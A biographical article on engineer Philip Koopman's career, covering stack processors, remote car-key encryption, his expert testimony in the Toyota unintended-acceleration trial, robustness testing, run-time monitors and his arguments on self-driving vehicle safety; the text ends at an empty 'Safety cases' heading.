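# Philip Koopman: career in embedded systems and autonomous vehicle safety

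## Education, submarine service and computer design in industry

Philip Koopman is an American computer engineer who works on the safety of computers inside other machines, especially self-driving cars. He taught at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 1996 until he retired in 2025, and he originated UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, according to GBH's *Philip Koopman*. His career matters to AI safety because machine-learning software now drives cars on public roads, where a mistake can kill someone, and he has spent almost thirty years studying what would make such vehicles safe.

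An embedded system is a computer built into a product that the buyer does not think of as a computer, such as a thermostat or a television. A system is safety-critical if a hardware or software defect in it can injure or kill someone. The computer that opens the throttle of a car engine is safety-critical because a fault in it may make the car speed up when the driver wants to stop. On 11 October 2013, testifying as an expert witness in a suit against Toyota, Koopman explained the danger to the jury in terms of energy. He said that a computer on a desk can do little harm, but once a computer has motors and can swing a robot arm or move a vehicle, engineers have to make sure that it does nothing dangerous even when some part of it fails. His testimony, recorded in the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Morning Trial Proceedings* (2013), also includes his fullest account of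 his early working life.

### Rensselaer and the Navy

Koopman studied computer engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where he earned his bachelor's and master's degrees. The US Navy paid through a Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) scholarship, and he served as an officer in return. The Org's career profile, *Philip Koopman*, dates his time at Rensselaer from 1978 to 1982. He took a course in artificial intelligence there in 1981, and he recalls that in those years he built a couple of artificial neurons and a fast expert system, a program that reasons from rules.

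The Org lists him as a sonar and weapons officer in the Navy from December 1982 to May 1987. He served on fast-attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, and was at one point in charge of all the computer systems on his boat. He then moved to a shore command, which The Org identifies as TRICCSMA, and helped build new computers for new submarines. Much of the rest of his service is secret, and he says he cannot explain why he has a combat medal from the Cold War.

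In an interview on the Embedded podcast, *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, Koopman recalled that each time the submarine left port, the crew had to check the position of hundreds of valves and openings before the first dive. Any one of them could flood the boat and kill everyone aboard. One person marked off every item on a laminated list with a grease pencil, and then a second person repeated the whole check. The newest officer got the hardest compartment, so Koopman checked the bow many times, which took about four hours each time.

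He says a checklist does not replace thinking, but it spares a clever person the effort of remembering what a list can hold. He now uses one to pack for every trip, and estimates that he forgets something on one or two per cent of trips, down from 20 or 30 per cent.

### Stack computers

In 1987, the year he left the Navy and began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, Koopman also published the design of an unusual processor, a stack computer. He published it from WISC Technologies, a company in La Honda, California. WISC was probably one of the "couple small startups" in which, according to ACM SIGAda's *Phil Koopman* (2016), he was a principal.

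Such a machine keeps the numbers it is working on in a stack and operates only on those at the top. Its programs use reverse Polish notation, which puts an operator after the numbers it applies to, so that 3 + 4 becomes 3 4 +. The machine places 3 on the empty stack, then 4 on top of it. At +, it removes the top two numbers, adds them and puts back the result, 7. Longer expressions need no brackets. The example in the University of Cambridge's *Reverse Polish Notation* is (3 + 5) * (7 – 2), which becomes 3 5 + 7 2 – *. The addition leaves 8, the subtraction puts 5 on top of it, and the multiplication leaves 40.

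On an ordinary processor, an add instruction has to specify which registers (small storage slots inside the processor) hold the two numbers. On a stack computer it doesn't, because the numbers are always on top of the stack. Instructions can therefore be very short, and the circuits that decode them can be simple. But anything lower in the stack is awkward to reach. A loop counter under several other numbers, for example, has to be moved to the top before the program can use it. Eric LaForest, in a University of Waterloo thesis on the history of these machines, counts that shuffling among their lasting weaknesses.

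*Writable Instruction Set, Stack Oriented Computers* (Koopman, 1987) opens by criticizing how designers choose a computer's instructions. They measure existing programs, find that these seldom call procedures (the small routines into which good programmers divide their work), and build hardware that runs long unbroken sequences fast. Programmers then avoid procedure calls because they are slow, so designers find few calls the next time they measure. Koopman thought this cycle made software worse. He cited the psychologist George Miller's evidence that people can handle about seven items at once, and concluded that a procedure should contain about seven operations, although programmers at the time accepted procedures a page or two long.

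To remedy this, he put two stacks into the hardware, one for data and one for the addresses to which a program returns when a procedure ends. A call could then save both without accessing main memory. In WISC Technologies' commercial machine, the CPU/32, every instruction had 32 bits. Nine selected an operation, 21 held the address of another instruction, and the last two specified whether to call, return or jump. The processor could fetch the next instruction while still carrying out the current operation, so most procedure calls took no extra time. Calls did take extra time when successive procedures each began with another call, with no operation to carry out first.

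The "writable" in the paper's title refers to microcode, the small internal steps that make up each of a processor's instructions. Manufacturers normally fix these steps. Koopman objected that a fixed set of elaborate instructions fits no programming language exactly. For instance, one language numbers the items in a list from zero and another from one. A compiler, the program that translates a language into machine instructions, often ignores the elaborate instructions altogether. Users of Koopman's machine could write their own instructions. A programmer would start with a simple general set, find the procedures that ran most often and move those into microcode. Since procedures and built-in instructions both took their inputs from the data stack, the programmer could swap one for the other without changing the surrounding program. Koopman and Glen Haydon obtained patents on a computer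 of this type in 1990 and 1991, listed in Patent Leaderboard's *Philip J. Koopman, Jr*.

Koopman aimed the 1987 paper at general-purpose computing, but by LaForest's account, stack machines of this generation found their niche in embedded control. UltraTechnology's *Multiple Stack Zero Operand Computers Today*, which comes from a developer of such chips and is openly partisan, gives a reason for the fit. Conventional fast processors depend on caches and pipelines that occasionally stall, so a routine that usually takes one microsecond may sometimes take a hundred. A controller that must always respond in time has to allow for the longer time.

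Koopman's book *Stack Computers: the new wave* came out in 1989. He announced it on 5 June of that year in *Stack Computer Book* (Koopman, 1989), a post to an online group for users of Forth, a stack-based programming language. The book surveyed about 70 machines and described seven new ones in detail, with block diagrams and instruction sets. The reviewer in Computing Reviews (*Stack computers*, 1990) found it worthwhile just for its commentary on the main hardware dispute of the time, between processors with a few simple instructions (RISC) and processors with many complex ones (CISC). In January 1997, on the front page of a web edition, Koopman wrote that the book was still the principal reference on Forth-style machines. LaForest, who had no stake in the matter, agreed nearly two decades after the book was published.

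### The doctorate and Harris Semiconductor

The thesis, *An Architecture for Combinator Graph Reduction* (1989), was about running lazy functional programs, in which the computer works out a value only when it is needed. A compiler can turn such a program into combinators, which are small fixed functions without variables. One of them, K, takes two inputs and returns the first, so K 5 x gives 5 without computing x. The program becomes a graph that links combinators to their inputs. To run it, the computer repeatedly replaces parts of the graph with simpler ones until only the answer remains.

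This was slow, partly because the computer had to inspect a tag at each point of the graph to decide what to do next. Koopman's method, TIGRE (Threaded Interpretive Graph Reduction Engine), made the graph itself executable, so the processor could run it directly. Koopman (2014), in *An Architecture for Combinator Graph Reduction*, a book with the same title as the thesis, covers versions for two standard processors of the 1980s, the VAX and the MIPS R2000, and considers what special hardware might add. Special hardware may not have been needed for a large gain, since Worley (1989), in *Combinator graph reduction*, told a forum on compilers that Koopman's system on ordinary hardware ran two to three times as fast as purpose-built machines of similar complexity that used the older methods.

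Koopman signed the June 1989 book announcement as a senior scientist at Harris Semiconductor, a chip maker. The Org lists him in that job from May 1989 to December 1990. He told the Oklahoma jury that he designed processors at Harris and laid out the gates, the elementary switching circuits, on the chips himself.

He did not tell the jury which chips these were. Harris sold the RTX family of stack processors for real-time control, and his book covers two of them, the 16-bit RTX 2000 and the 32-bit RTX 32P. Koopman cannot have originated the RTX 2000, which LaForest traces to a chip by Charles Moore, the inventor of Forth. Harris licensed Moore's design in 1987, two years before Koopman arrived. Radiation-resistant versions of the RTX 2000 later flew on several NASA missions. UltraTechnology credits Koopman with design work on a number of the machines in his book, but that does not establish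 what he contributed to either Harris chip.

### Car keys at United Technologies

Koopman worked at United Technologies' central research laboratory from March 1991 to December 1995, according to The Org. The company owned the jet engine maker Pratt & Whitney and the air conditioner maker Carrier, along with sonar and automotive businesses, and he saw problems from all of them. His best-documented product from these years is the encryption in remote car keys.

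A simple remote key sends the same radio code at every press. Anyone nearby with a receiver can record the code and play it back later, and the car cannot distinguish the copy from the original. Koopman and his colleague Alan Finn described how easily this could happen in a December 1994 patent, *Cryptographic authentication of transmitted messages using pseudorandom numbers* (Google Patents). A thief sitting in another car could, unnoticed, record repeated transmissions from a vehicle in a reserved space at work, or broadcast vast numbers of guesses in an airport car park.

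The defence is a code that changes with every press of the button. In the usual version, as SecurityWeek explains, the key encrypts a counter and the car accepts only a new value. The patent uses two sequences of pseudorandom numbers, which look random but can be reproduced by anyone with the right secrets. The key and the car hold the same secret starting values in two shift registers, one of 20 bits and one of 19. A shift register is a row of bits that all move one place at each step. The bit that drops off the end returns to the beginning and, if it is a 1, also flips certain other bits according to a secret pattern. Each press advances the registers by one to three steps.

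The key then mixes in the driver's command using exclusive OR, which compares two bits and yields 1 only if they differ. If the last five bits of a register are 01101 and the unlock command is 00011, exclusive OR gives 01110, and applying 01101 again gives back 00011. Next, the key scrambles all 39 bits in 39 more rounds of shifting, using a third secret pattern, and transmits the result with its identification number in a 64-bit message.

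The receiver in the car looks up the secrets for that key, reverses the scrambling, advances its own two registers and compares the numbers. If they match, it recovers the command and the doors unlock. If the driver has pressed the button out of range, the key's registers will be ahead of the car's, and the receiver advances its own until it finds a match. A thief who replays an old recording sends a number that the car's registers have already passed, so the comparison fails. The patent describes one version of the scheme, and production cars may have used another.

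Koopman testified that his was one of the two big algorithms in use from about 1994, and that General Motors and several other companies adopted it. He also designed the factory equipment that loaded secret numbers into the keys. Koopman (2010) recalled on his blog that the market was too sensitive to cost for industrial-strength encryption. It helped that someone at the customer understood cryptography and backed him when he refused to go below a certain price. He had never heard of anyone breaking the algorithm during its ten-year design life. This is weak evidence that the algorithm was strong because, as he noted, people probably knew of the flaws in KeeLoq, a competing system, well before anyone published an attack.

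He was harshest on competitors who made what he called "rookie mistakes", such as putting the same manufacturer key in every device. Six years later, in *Lock It and Still Lose It*, Garcia, Oswald and colleagues described the same mistake in most Volkswagen Group vehicles made since 1995, whose keyless entry relied on a few master keys that the researchers were able to recover.

Koopman told the jury that he had 26 patents from his time in industry, several of them automotive. Patent Leaderboard counts 30 over his whole career, and lists ten under RTX, the corporate successor of United Technologies (unrelated to the Harris RTX chips), and five under Otis Elevator. He said he left industry because he wanted to spend about half his time on applied work and half on research. He also enjoyed teaching, and people he knew at Carnegie Mellon invited him there. He joined the faculty in January 1996,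 and says he began working on the safety of self-driving cars at about the same time.

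## Design reviews and the Toyota unintended-acceleration trial

While he taught at Carnegie Mellon, Koopman also worked as a consultant. He visited companies to review the software in their products, such as compressors, thermostats and equipment for petrochemical plants. He told the Oklahoma jury that he had done about 135 of these design reviews by October 2013, and the total later passed 200. He was reviewing automotive systems for safety as early as 2002. Many of the other products posed no danger to anyone, but he used much the same methods on them because a company that makes a million units still has to get the software right.

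He wrote down the mistakes he found. Most teams made only one or two, but together the mistakes filled a book, *Better Embedded System Software*, which he wrote in 2009 and published in 2010. Each chapter describes a mistake and explains how to avoid it. He used the book to teach first-year master's students, and several other universities adopted it.

One chapter is titled "Global Variables Are Evil". A variable is a place in memory that holds a number, like a cell in a spreadsheet, and every part of a program can read and change a global variable. Suppose a global variable holds the angle to which a car's throttle should open, and the angle comes out wrong. Any line in the program could have caused the error, and to find it an engineer may have to work out which parts ran and in what order. The engineer has far less to check if only one small routine can change the variable. Programmers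 have known about the problem since the 1970s. The engine control software in a 2005 Toyota Camry had about 10,000 global variables. Koopman said the right number is zero in theory and perhaps five or ten in practice.

### The crash and the lawsuit

On 20 September 2007, Jean Bookout, 76, was leaving Highway 69 in Oklahoma in a 2005 Camry with her friend Barbara Schwarz when she found that she could not stop. She pulled the parking brake, and the rear tyres left skid marks 100 feet long on one side and 50 on the other, according to *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout* by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy critical of Toyota. The car crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Schwarz died, and Bookout was severely injured.

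Bookout and the representatives of Schwarz's estate sued Toyota, alleging that software defects in the electronic throttle control had made the car accelerate (Insurance Journal, *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3 Million Verdict*, 2013). Their lawyers asked Koopman whether the throttle system was safe. He had been working on similar suits against Toyota since June 2012 but had never testified at a trial. His testimony took up most of 11 October 2013. The court reporter marked every page of both transcripts from that day as not proofread, and some of the numbers and names in them are unreliable.

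Koopman had not seen Toyota's source code. He had asked for access several times, but Toyota objected, and the judge overseeing the wider litigation refused to add to the 12 experts for the plaintiffs who already had it. He worked instead from Toyota's confidential design documents, sworn statements by employees of Toyota and its supplier Denso, and NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011). He also relied on the reports of Michael Barr, an embedded-systems expert whose team had spent about two years analysing the code. Koopman told the jury that not seeing the code was less of a handicap than it might seem, because he did most of his safety reviews before any code was written.

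### How the throttle worked

The throttle is a valve that lets air into the engine, and the amount of air determines the engine's power. In older cars a cable connected it to the accelerator pedal. Toyota replaced the cable with electronics in the 2002 Camry. Koopman did not object to this in principle, because a safely designed computer can control the throttle and save fuel.

He took the jury through the system in order. The pedal has two position sensors, and each sends a voltage to a circuit board. There, an analogue-to-digital converter in a custom-made monitor chip turns the voltages into numbers. The converter passes both pedal readings to a small processor in the same chip and to a separate main processor. The main processor calculates how far the throttle should open, allowing for loads such as the air conditioner, and a motor moves the throttle valve.

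Both processors also run failsafes, which reduce or cut the engine's power when they detect a fault. NASA identified five failsafe modes, one of which limits the throttle opening to about 18 degrees if a pedal sensor fails. If a failsafe cuts the electricity to the motor, springs return the valve nearly to its idling position.

### The single point of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose fault alone can make the whole system dangerous. Koopman said that avoiding them is probably the most important rule in safety-critical design, and that every safety standard he had seen forbids them. An engineer cannot satisfy the rule by arguing that a fault is unlikely or by guarding only against the expected kinds of failure, because with millions of cars on the road, other kinds will occur.

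In the Camry, Koopman pointed to the converter. The pedal has two sensors, so if a sensor or wire breaks, their readings disagree and a failsafe acts. But both voltages go through the same converter. If it fails so that both readings match a pedal pressed to the floor, the two processors will act on them, and neither has another source to compare them with. The converter might also freeze and keep sending the old pedal position after the driver lifts a foot. He accepted that the failsafes would probably catch most converter faults, but he knew of none that would catch them all.

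The remedy Koopman described is common in railways, aircraft and chemical plants. Each of two sensors feeds its own processor, which converts the signal, and the processors then compare results. They carry on if the results are close, such as 15 and 16 degrees, but shut the system down if they are far apart, such as 16 and 30. This works only if a fault in one half cannot spread to the other. Engineers call each half a fault containment region, and in Koopman's view Toyota's two chips formed a single region. He compared Toyota's design to an airliner with two engines and two fuel pumps, in which the computer on one engine can switch off both pumps.

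Toyota's own documents gave Koopman some support. One set of slides contained a sentence about never letting a malfunction go undetected, and someone had added a note that "redundancy does not exist for everything" and that only one processor converted the pedal signals. Koopman said he could not testify to what Toyota knew, but his impression was that whoever wrote the note understood the danger.

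### Soft errors, poor code and the limits of testing

Soft errors are one reason a converter or a processor can go wrong. Charged particles, which cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, sometimes strike a chip and change a stored 1 to a 0 or the reverse. The program then works with a wrong number until the memory is rewritten. Koopman told the jury that this happens to a laptop about once a year, or about a million times a year across a million laptops.

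He then roughly estimated how often dangerous hardware faults would occur in Camrys. The engineering literature gives a rate of one hardware fault per chip every 10,000 to 100,000 hours, and about 2 per cent of these faults are dangerous. If 430,000 cars each run for an hour a day, they accumulate about 157 million hours in a year. At the lower fault rate, that gives 1,570 faults a year, of which about 31 are dangerous, or one every 11.6 days. The higher rate gives about 314 dangerous faults a year.

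Standard protections include keeping two copies of a number and comparing them, and storing extra check bits in memory. Koopman said that Toyota had duplicated only some variables and that the 2005 car's working memory had no check bits, but NASA's report lists error correction on memory among the car's protections. Koopman accepted that Toyota had error correction on the memory that holds the program. The two accounts agree if NASA meant only that memory, but the report's wording is unclear on this.

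Bugs can also corrupt memory, and Koopman thought Toyota's code probably contained many. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association publishes rules, called MISRA-C, for writing safe code in the programming language C. One rule, which Toyota's code did not break, forbids a single equals sign, which overwrites a value, where the programmer probably meant a double one, which compares two values. Barr counted 81,514 violations of the rules. A Toyota engineer had published a rule of thumb that there is about one major bug for every 30 violations, which would imply 2,717 major bugs. Koopman did not present this figure as exact, but said "it is not ten". The function that calculated the throttle angle scored 146 on a standard measure of the number of paths through code. Engineers consider code that scores above 50 impossible to test properly.

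He also criticized Toyota's working practices. He found no written evidence that its engineers had systematically checked each other's code, and in a safety review he treats an unrecorded check as one that never happened. He called Toyota's safety culture, or how seriously its managers and employees treated safety, defective. His main example was an employee who had investigated between 10 and 50 reports of unintended acceleration. The employee testified that he had never considered software as a possible cause because the car had failsafes. Koopman thought that an investigator who finds nothing else wrong with a car should obviously consider software next.

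Toyota relied heavily on test driving. Koopman credited it with 35 million miles, which he put at roughly a million hours. The transcript also gives 12 million hours, but that would mean an average speed of about three miles an hour. A million hours of driving will tend to reveal faults that occur once in a million hours. But 400,000 Camrys driven an hour a day are driven for about 145 million hours in a year, so their owners will encounter much rarer faults that Toyota's drivers never saw.

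Ordinary driving tests will not reveal some faults, because nobody can change a chosen bit in the memory of an unmodified car. To see the effects of these faults, engineers have to cause them on purpose, which is called fault injection. Koopman cited a 2001 experiment in which researchers flipped bits in a car engine's throttle controller and the throttle opened fully. He argued that a company that designs a system to stay safe when something breaks does not know whether the design works unless it tests the system by breaking something.

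### Toyota's case

Toyota's lawyer, J. Randolph Bibb, began by questioning Koopman about his work on the case and his experience. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) records that Koopman charged $580 an hour and had produced his first 96-page report on the throttle system in about a month. He had never designed a throttle control for a production car or investigated a crash, and he had seen Bookout's car and the ramp only in pictures. He had not checked whether other cars of the same model year had separate converters. A Toyota witness had testified that only five carmakers complied with the MISRA coding rules at the time. Koopman replied that Toyota could use another standard if it was as good, but that he had seen no sign of one.

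Bibb had a stronger point about the failsafes. In tests by other experts, engineers deliberately stopped one of the programs running on the main processor and the car accelerated, but the throttle closed almost at once every time someone then pressed the brake. Koopman agreed, but said the car would have kept accelerating until someone did. He also cited another witness's evidence that if the driver's foot was already on the brake when the program stopped, the failsafe would not act until the driver lifted it completely. That could matter to someone braking on an exit ramp.

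Koopman also had to admit an error. In an earlier case he had repeated Barr's mistaken statement that the monitor chip could not independently cut power to the throttle motor, and had called this another single point of failure. Koopman said that none of his other opinions depended on it. That seems right for the converter, since he had the chip's documentation and Toyota's own slides, but the error shows how much he relied on Barr for what was in the code.

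The government's findings were the most substantial part of Toyota's defence. NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no software defect that would by itself cause unintended acceleration. They identified only two ways the electronics might open the throttle wide without leaving an error code. One required two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors. The other required a main processor malfunction that the monitor failed to detect, and the engineers found no path in the code that would cause such a malfunction.

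NHTSA, the car-safety regulator that had commissioned the work, reported alongside NASA. It blamed pedals that stuck or were trapped by floor mats, for which Toyota had already recalled more than seven million vehicles, and drivers who pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. Its inspectors examined cars involved in reported incidents in 2010, some of which carried data recorders. With one exception, a trapped pedal, the evidence indicated that the driver had been pressing the accelerator and had braked late or not at all, according to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011). Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further, saying that there was no electronic cause, "Period," according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

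Koopman answered that NASA had not concluded this. Its engineers had looked for a particular kind of repeatable defect and had not found one, but they had written that the lack of proof did not make such a defect impossible. He also believed that they never had the monitor chip's software. This conflicts with NASA's account, because NASA wrote in its report that the team had unrestricted access to the source code. Koopman based his belief on his reading of the report and on a Toyota engineer's testimony that morning. If he was right, NASA could not have fully checked the component meant to catch failures of the main processor.

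Koopman also told the jury that NASA had found a single point of failure in the design. Under questioning from Bibb, he conceded that those words do not appear in NASA's report, and that he had left out its finding that the car's safety features guard against single failures and some double ones. Koopman was relying on NASA's description of the throttle control as a "simplex system", meaning a system with only one fault containment region. A paper that NASA cited for the term explains that self-checks in such a system might catch 19 faults out of 20. Koopman considered the design unsafe by definition because the checks could miss some faults. NASA was trying to explain what had happened to drivers, and for that purpose the frequency of the missed faults matters a great deal.

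His evidence on this question was weak. He had estimated one dangerous fault every 11.6 days among 430,000 cars, but conceded that he had used general industry numbers and had not accounted for the failsafes. NASA put reports of unintended acceleration at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year, or roughly four a year for that many cars. Koopman replied that drivers rarely report a fault that vanishes when they brake. That is plausible, but it leaves the true rate unknown.

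### The verdict and the Barus Award

Koopman said that the throttle system was defective, that it could reasonably be expected to produce unintended acceleration, and that nothing he had read about the accident ruled this out. He gave no opinion on what caused Bookout's crash. When Bibb asked whether a fault in the system was the likely cause, he answered that he had not done the work needed to say so, and that nobody had asked him to. The plaintiffs left the question of cause to other witnesses. Barr testified that several problems in the software could have made the Camry accelerate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013).

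On 24 October 2013 the jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded them $3 million, half to Bookout and half to Schwarz's estate. The jurors held Toyota liable for a defective product but rejected Bookout's claim of deceit, according to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* for her claims. They found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for her rights but not with malice, and reached the same two conclusions in the court's *Verdict Form* for the estate. Neither form had a place to specify the defect, so the forms don't show which of the experts' arguments persuaded the jury. The verdict may not have been unanimous, since Oklahoma required only nine of the 12 jurors to agree.

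The next day, before the jury could decide on punitive damages, the two sides reached a confidential settlement. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers told the Press Herald that Toyota had agreed not to appeal. Toyota said it strongly disagreed with the verdict. It had won three earlier jury trials over sudden acceleration, but the Los Angeles Times noted that none of those plaintiffs had alleged the software defect Barr described.

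In 2018 the IEEE, a professional association for engineers, gave Koopman the Carl Barus Award for outstanding service in the public interest. Digital Futures' *Re-imagining Safety Engineering for Embodied AI Systems* (2025) attributes the award to his work promoting the safety of computer systems in cars.

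## Robustness testing, Edge Case Research and the UL 4600 standard

In 1995, a year before Koopman joined Carnegie Mellon, the university's NavLab project drove a self-steering car 2,800 miles to San Diego, with the driver's hands off the wheel for 98 per cent of the way. Koopman told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that NavLab gave him his first experience of self-driving car safety, and that the industry had since spent perhaps $100 billion on the remaining 2 per cent.

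In 1998 Koopman and a colleague published a plan for introducing automated highways in stages, starting with simple technology in easy conditions and adding more sophisticated functions as conditions grew harder. Over the next two decades, he spent much of his time studying how software fails. He returned to the idea of staged introduction nearly twenty years after the plan, according to *City Infrastructure for Safe Autonomy* (2017), a white paper from Edge Case Research, the company he co-founded.

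### Ballista

Soon after he arrived, Koopman launched the Ballista project on robustness testing, which means feeding software invalid or extreme inputs to see whether it fails badly or handles them. Companies had begun to build critical systems from off-the-shelf software, much of it written for desktop computers, where a crash does little harm. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) gave the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because its engineers reused Ariane 4 navigation software that could not handle the new rocket's flight conditions.

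Testers normally need a description of what a program should do, and software buyers often don't have one. Ballista needed only the rule "doesn't crash, doesn't hang", which a computer can check automatically.

For each type of input, the team prepared a pool of valid and invalid values. The pool for whole numbers included 0, 1, −1 and the largest number the computer can store. The pool for files included one open for reading, one open for writing and one that the tester had already deleted. Ballista then called each function with combinations of these values. The function that reads from a file takes three inputs, with 13, 15 and 16 possible values, so it gets 3,120 tests.

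The pools need valid values because one bad input can hide another. On several systems, the function that writes to a file does nothing when the number of characters to write is zero, so it returns safely even if the memory address is bad. The same address causes a crash when the number of characters is valid.

The method took little effort because functions share input types. The team tested 233 functions with 20 types and 190 test values, without writing a separate test program for each function. A full run took about three hours on a workstation.

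Ballista graded failures on a scale that Koopman, Sung and colleagues had introduced in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*. Its five grades spell CRASH:

| Grade | What happens |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole computer crashes or hangs |
| Restart | The program hangs |
| Abort | The program stops abnormally |
| Silent | The function reports no error when it should |
| Hindering | The function reports the wrong error |

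Ballista could not detect silent or hindering failures, since a tester has to know the right response to recognize them.

The 1998 study covered ten operating systems that offered POSIX, a standard set of functions for handling files, text, arithmetic and other tasks. Depending on the system, between 42 and 63 per cent of the functions failed at least one test. To compare systems, the team averaged the percentage of tests that each function failed, so that every function counted equally regardless of how many tests it had. The average was lowest on AIX, at 9.99 per cent, and highest on QNX, at 22.69 per cent. Linux scored 12.54 per cent. On three of the systems, Irix, HP-UX and LynxOS, a call to a single function crashed the whole computer.

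These figures do not mean that QNX was twice as likely as AIX to fail in ordinary use, because the team chose many of the inputs to cause trouble and one bug can fail hundreds of tests. POSIX also permits some of the failures. For example, two functions that make a program jump to a given address failed every test on one system, but the standard does not require them to handle an invalid address. Still, mature commercial software often failed on inputs that a bug elsewhere in a system could easily produce.

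### Robots and run-time monitors

The same approach suits robot software, whose parts also pass values to each other. For example, a tester might send a robot's path-planning program a negative distance to an obstacle. Koopman led Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures, a project funded by the US Department of Defense. Michael Wagner, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center, managed it. According to Edge Case Research, the project's tools exposed failures in unmanned vehicles that ordinary testing generally misses. Koopman then led a second Defense Department project on robustness testing.

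Ballista's rule is too weak for a robot, because the software can keep running while the vehicle drives into a wall. The tester also needs rules about what the vehicle may do, such as a maximum speed. Engineers can build these rules into a run-time monitor, a separate, simpler component that checks the system while it operates and stops unsafe behaviour. Wagner designed one for the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator, a nine-ton, six-wheeled unmanned vehicle for the US Army. The Army's test command relied on the monitor when it cleared the vehicle for experiments with soldiers.

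Suppose a monitor on a vehicle of this kind has to prevent collisions. The vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second, the monitor needs half a second to react, and the brakes reduce the speed by 4 metres per second every second. The vehicle will cover 5 metres before it starts to brake and 12.5 metres while braking, so it needs 17.5 metres to stop. If the monitor's sensor detects an obstacle 18 metres ahead, the monitor does nothing. If the main software has not slowed the vehicle by the time the gap shrinks to 17.5 metres, the monitor cuts the power and applies the brakes.

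The monitor does not need route data or obstacle recognition, so its program can be short enough for engineers to check thoroughly, even if the main software uses machine learning that nobody can check that way. But the monitor needs its own sensor and its own connection to the brakes. Otherwise one fault could disable both the driving software and the monitor, which was Koopman's complaint about Toyota's throttle. A monitor also enforces only the rules its designers thought of, and stopping is not always safe, for instance in the fast lane of a motorway.

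### Edge Case Research

Koopman and Wagner founded Edge Case Research in Pittsburgh to sell this kind of expertise. The founding year is listed as 2014 in the company's white paper but as 2013 in the founders' CVs in the same document. Wagner was chief executive. Koopman was chief scientist in 2017 and later chief technology officer, and he kept his university post throughout.

At first the company mostly sold services. In October 2016 Koopman listed them on his blog as design reviews, robustness testing and software safety (*Security Plan Tutorial*). Its customers made robots, self-driving cars, consumer electronics and industrial controls. In 2017 the company offered to help Pittsburgh make its streets easier for self-driving cars. It suggested that police officers directing traffic could carry radio beacons and that school buses could broadcast a signal when their stop signs were out,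 so that cars would not have to rely on cameras alone.

The company's first major product was Hologram, software that looks for situations in which a self-driving car's machine learning fails to detect a pedestrian, a vehicle or another road user. Developers can then retrain the car on those situations. In June 2019 investors put $7 million into the company to develop Hologram, according to Symonds (2019) in *Edge Case Research secures funding to develop AV safety assessment software*. The simulation company ANSYS and Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, led the investment. The insurer Liberty Mutual also invested and agreed to try Hologram, according to Business Insurance's *Liberty Mutual invests in autonomous vehicle industry* (2019). Davidson (2019) reported in *Pittsburgh self-driving safety firm Edge Case announces $7 million in funding* that Edge Case Research had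 about 40 employees, up from just over ten two years earlier, and planned to hire 20 more. Smart Business Dealmakers reported a later round of $8 million, and investment databases list another $12 million in 2021.

Neither Koopman nor the company seems to have announced when he left. The company's name is on the last slide of a talk he gave in February 2021. A year later, in *Testimony on SB 379 (Opposition)* (2022), he told Kansas legislators about his work at Carnegie Mellon and on safety standards, including UL 4600, but did not mention the company. He probably left between those dates, but the evidence is weak because he may have had other reasons not to mention the company to legislators. His recent biography at GBH also omits it.

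The company now operates as Edge Case. Nathan Parker, who had worked at the self-driving truck company Kodiak Robotics, replaced Wagner as chief executive in October 2024, and Wagner became chief product officer, according to Edge Case Research's *Edge Case Appoints Nathan Parker as New Chief Executive Officer*. The company has since launched Guardian, software that links a product's design, hazards and test results to its makers' safety claims and shows which claims a design change affects. Six customers had signed up at the launch, according to Help Net Security's *Edge Case launches Guardian, an AI platform for tracking risk*.

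### Why road testing is not enough

While they were building the company, Koopman and Wagner argued publicly that test driving alone could not show a self-driving car to be safe. They wrote two papers on the problem, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016) and *Autonomous Vehicle Safety: An Interdisciplinary Challenge* (2017). In a September 2016 newspaper article, which Koopman reproduced on his blog, they said that even 100 million miles of driving would not show that the cars were as safe as an average human driver.

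American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet that was equally dangerous would have a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without killing anyone, and a fleet twice as dangerous would have a 14 per cent chance. Driving 100 million miles without a death is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is safe. It would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe as the average human driver.

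The software will also change along the way, and a new version may behave differently. The government's draft policy required a new safety assessment only after a "significant" update. Koopman and Wagner pointed out that a company could avoid the assessment by numbering a major update 8.6.1 instead of 9.0. They wanted an independent check of every change that might affect safety. To keep this practical, they suggested running critical and non-critical functions on separate computers, so that adding an icon to the radio display could not affect pedestrian detection.

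Machine learning makes the problem harder because engineers cannot read what the system has learned. A car might stop for every pedestrian in testing because it has learned that heads are round, then fail to recognize someone in an unusual hat. The white paper describes a published experiment in which a neural network no longer recognized a school bus after researchers changed the picture too slightly for a person to notice.

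The 2016 paper suggested initially limiting the surprises a vehicle would face, much as Koopman had proposed for highways in 1998. A company could keep a safety operator in the car, drive only on closed roads in good weather, or rely on detailed maps, and relax these limits as it gathered evidence. The 2017 paper described wider social and technical difficulties, which the founders thought engineers could not solve one at a time.

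Large robotaxi fleets may eventually drive far enough to measure their death rate, but only after years on public roads, which is too late to help anyone decide whether to launch them. Koopman still objects to relying on miles driven. The notes to a September podcast, *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), list changing software and new cities with different conditions among the reasons a good record may not last.

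### Safety cases

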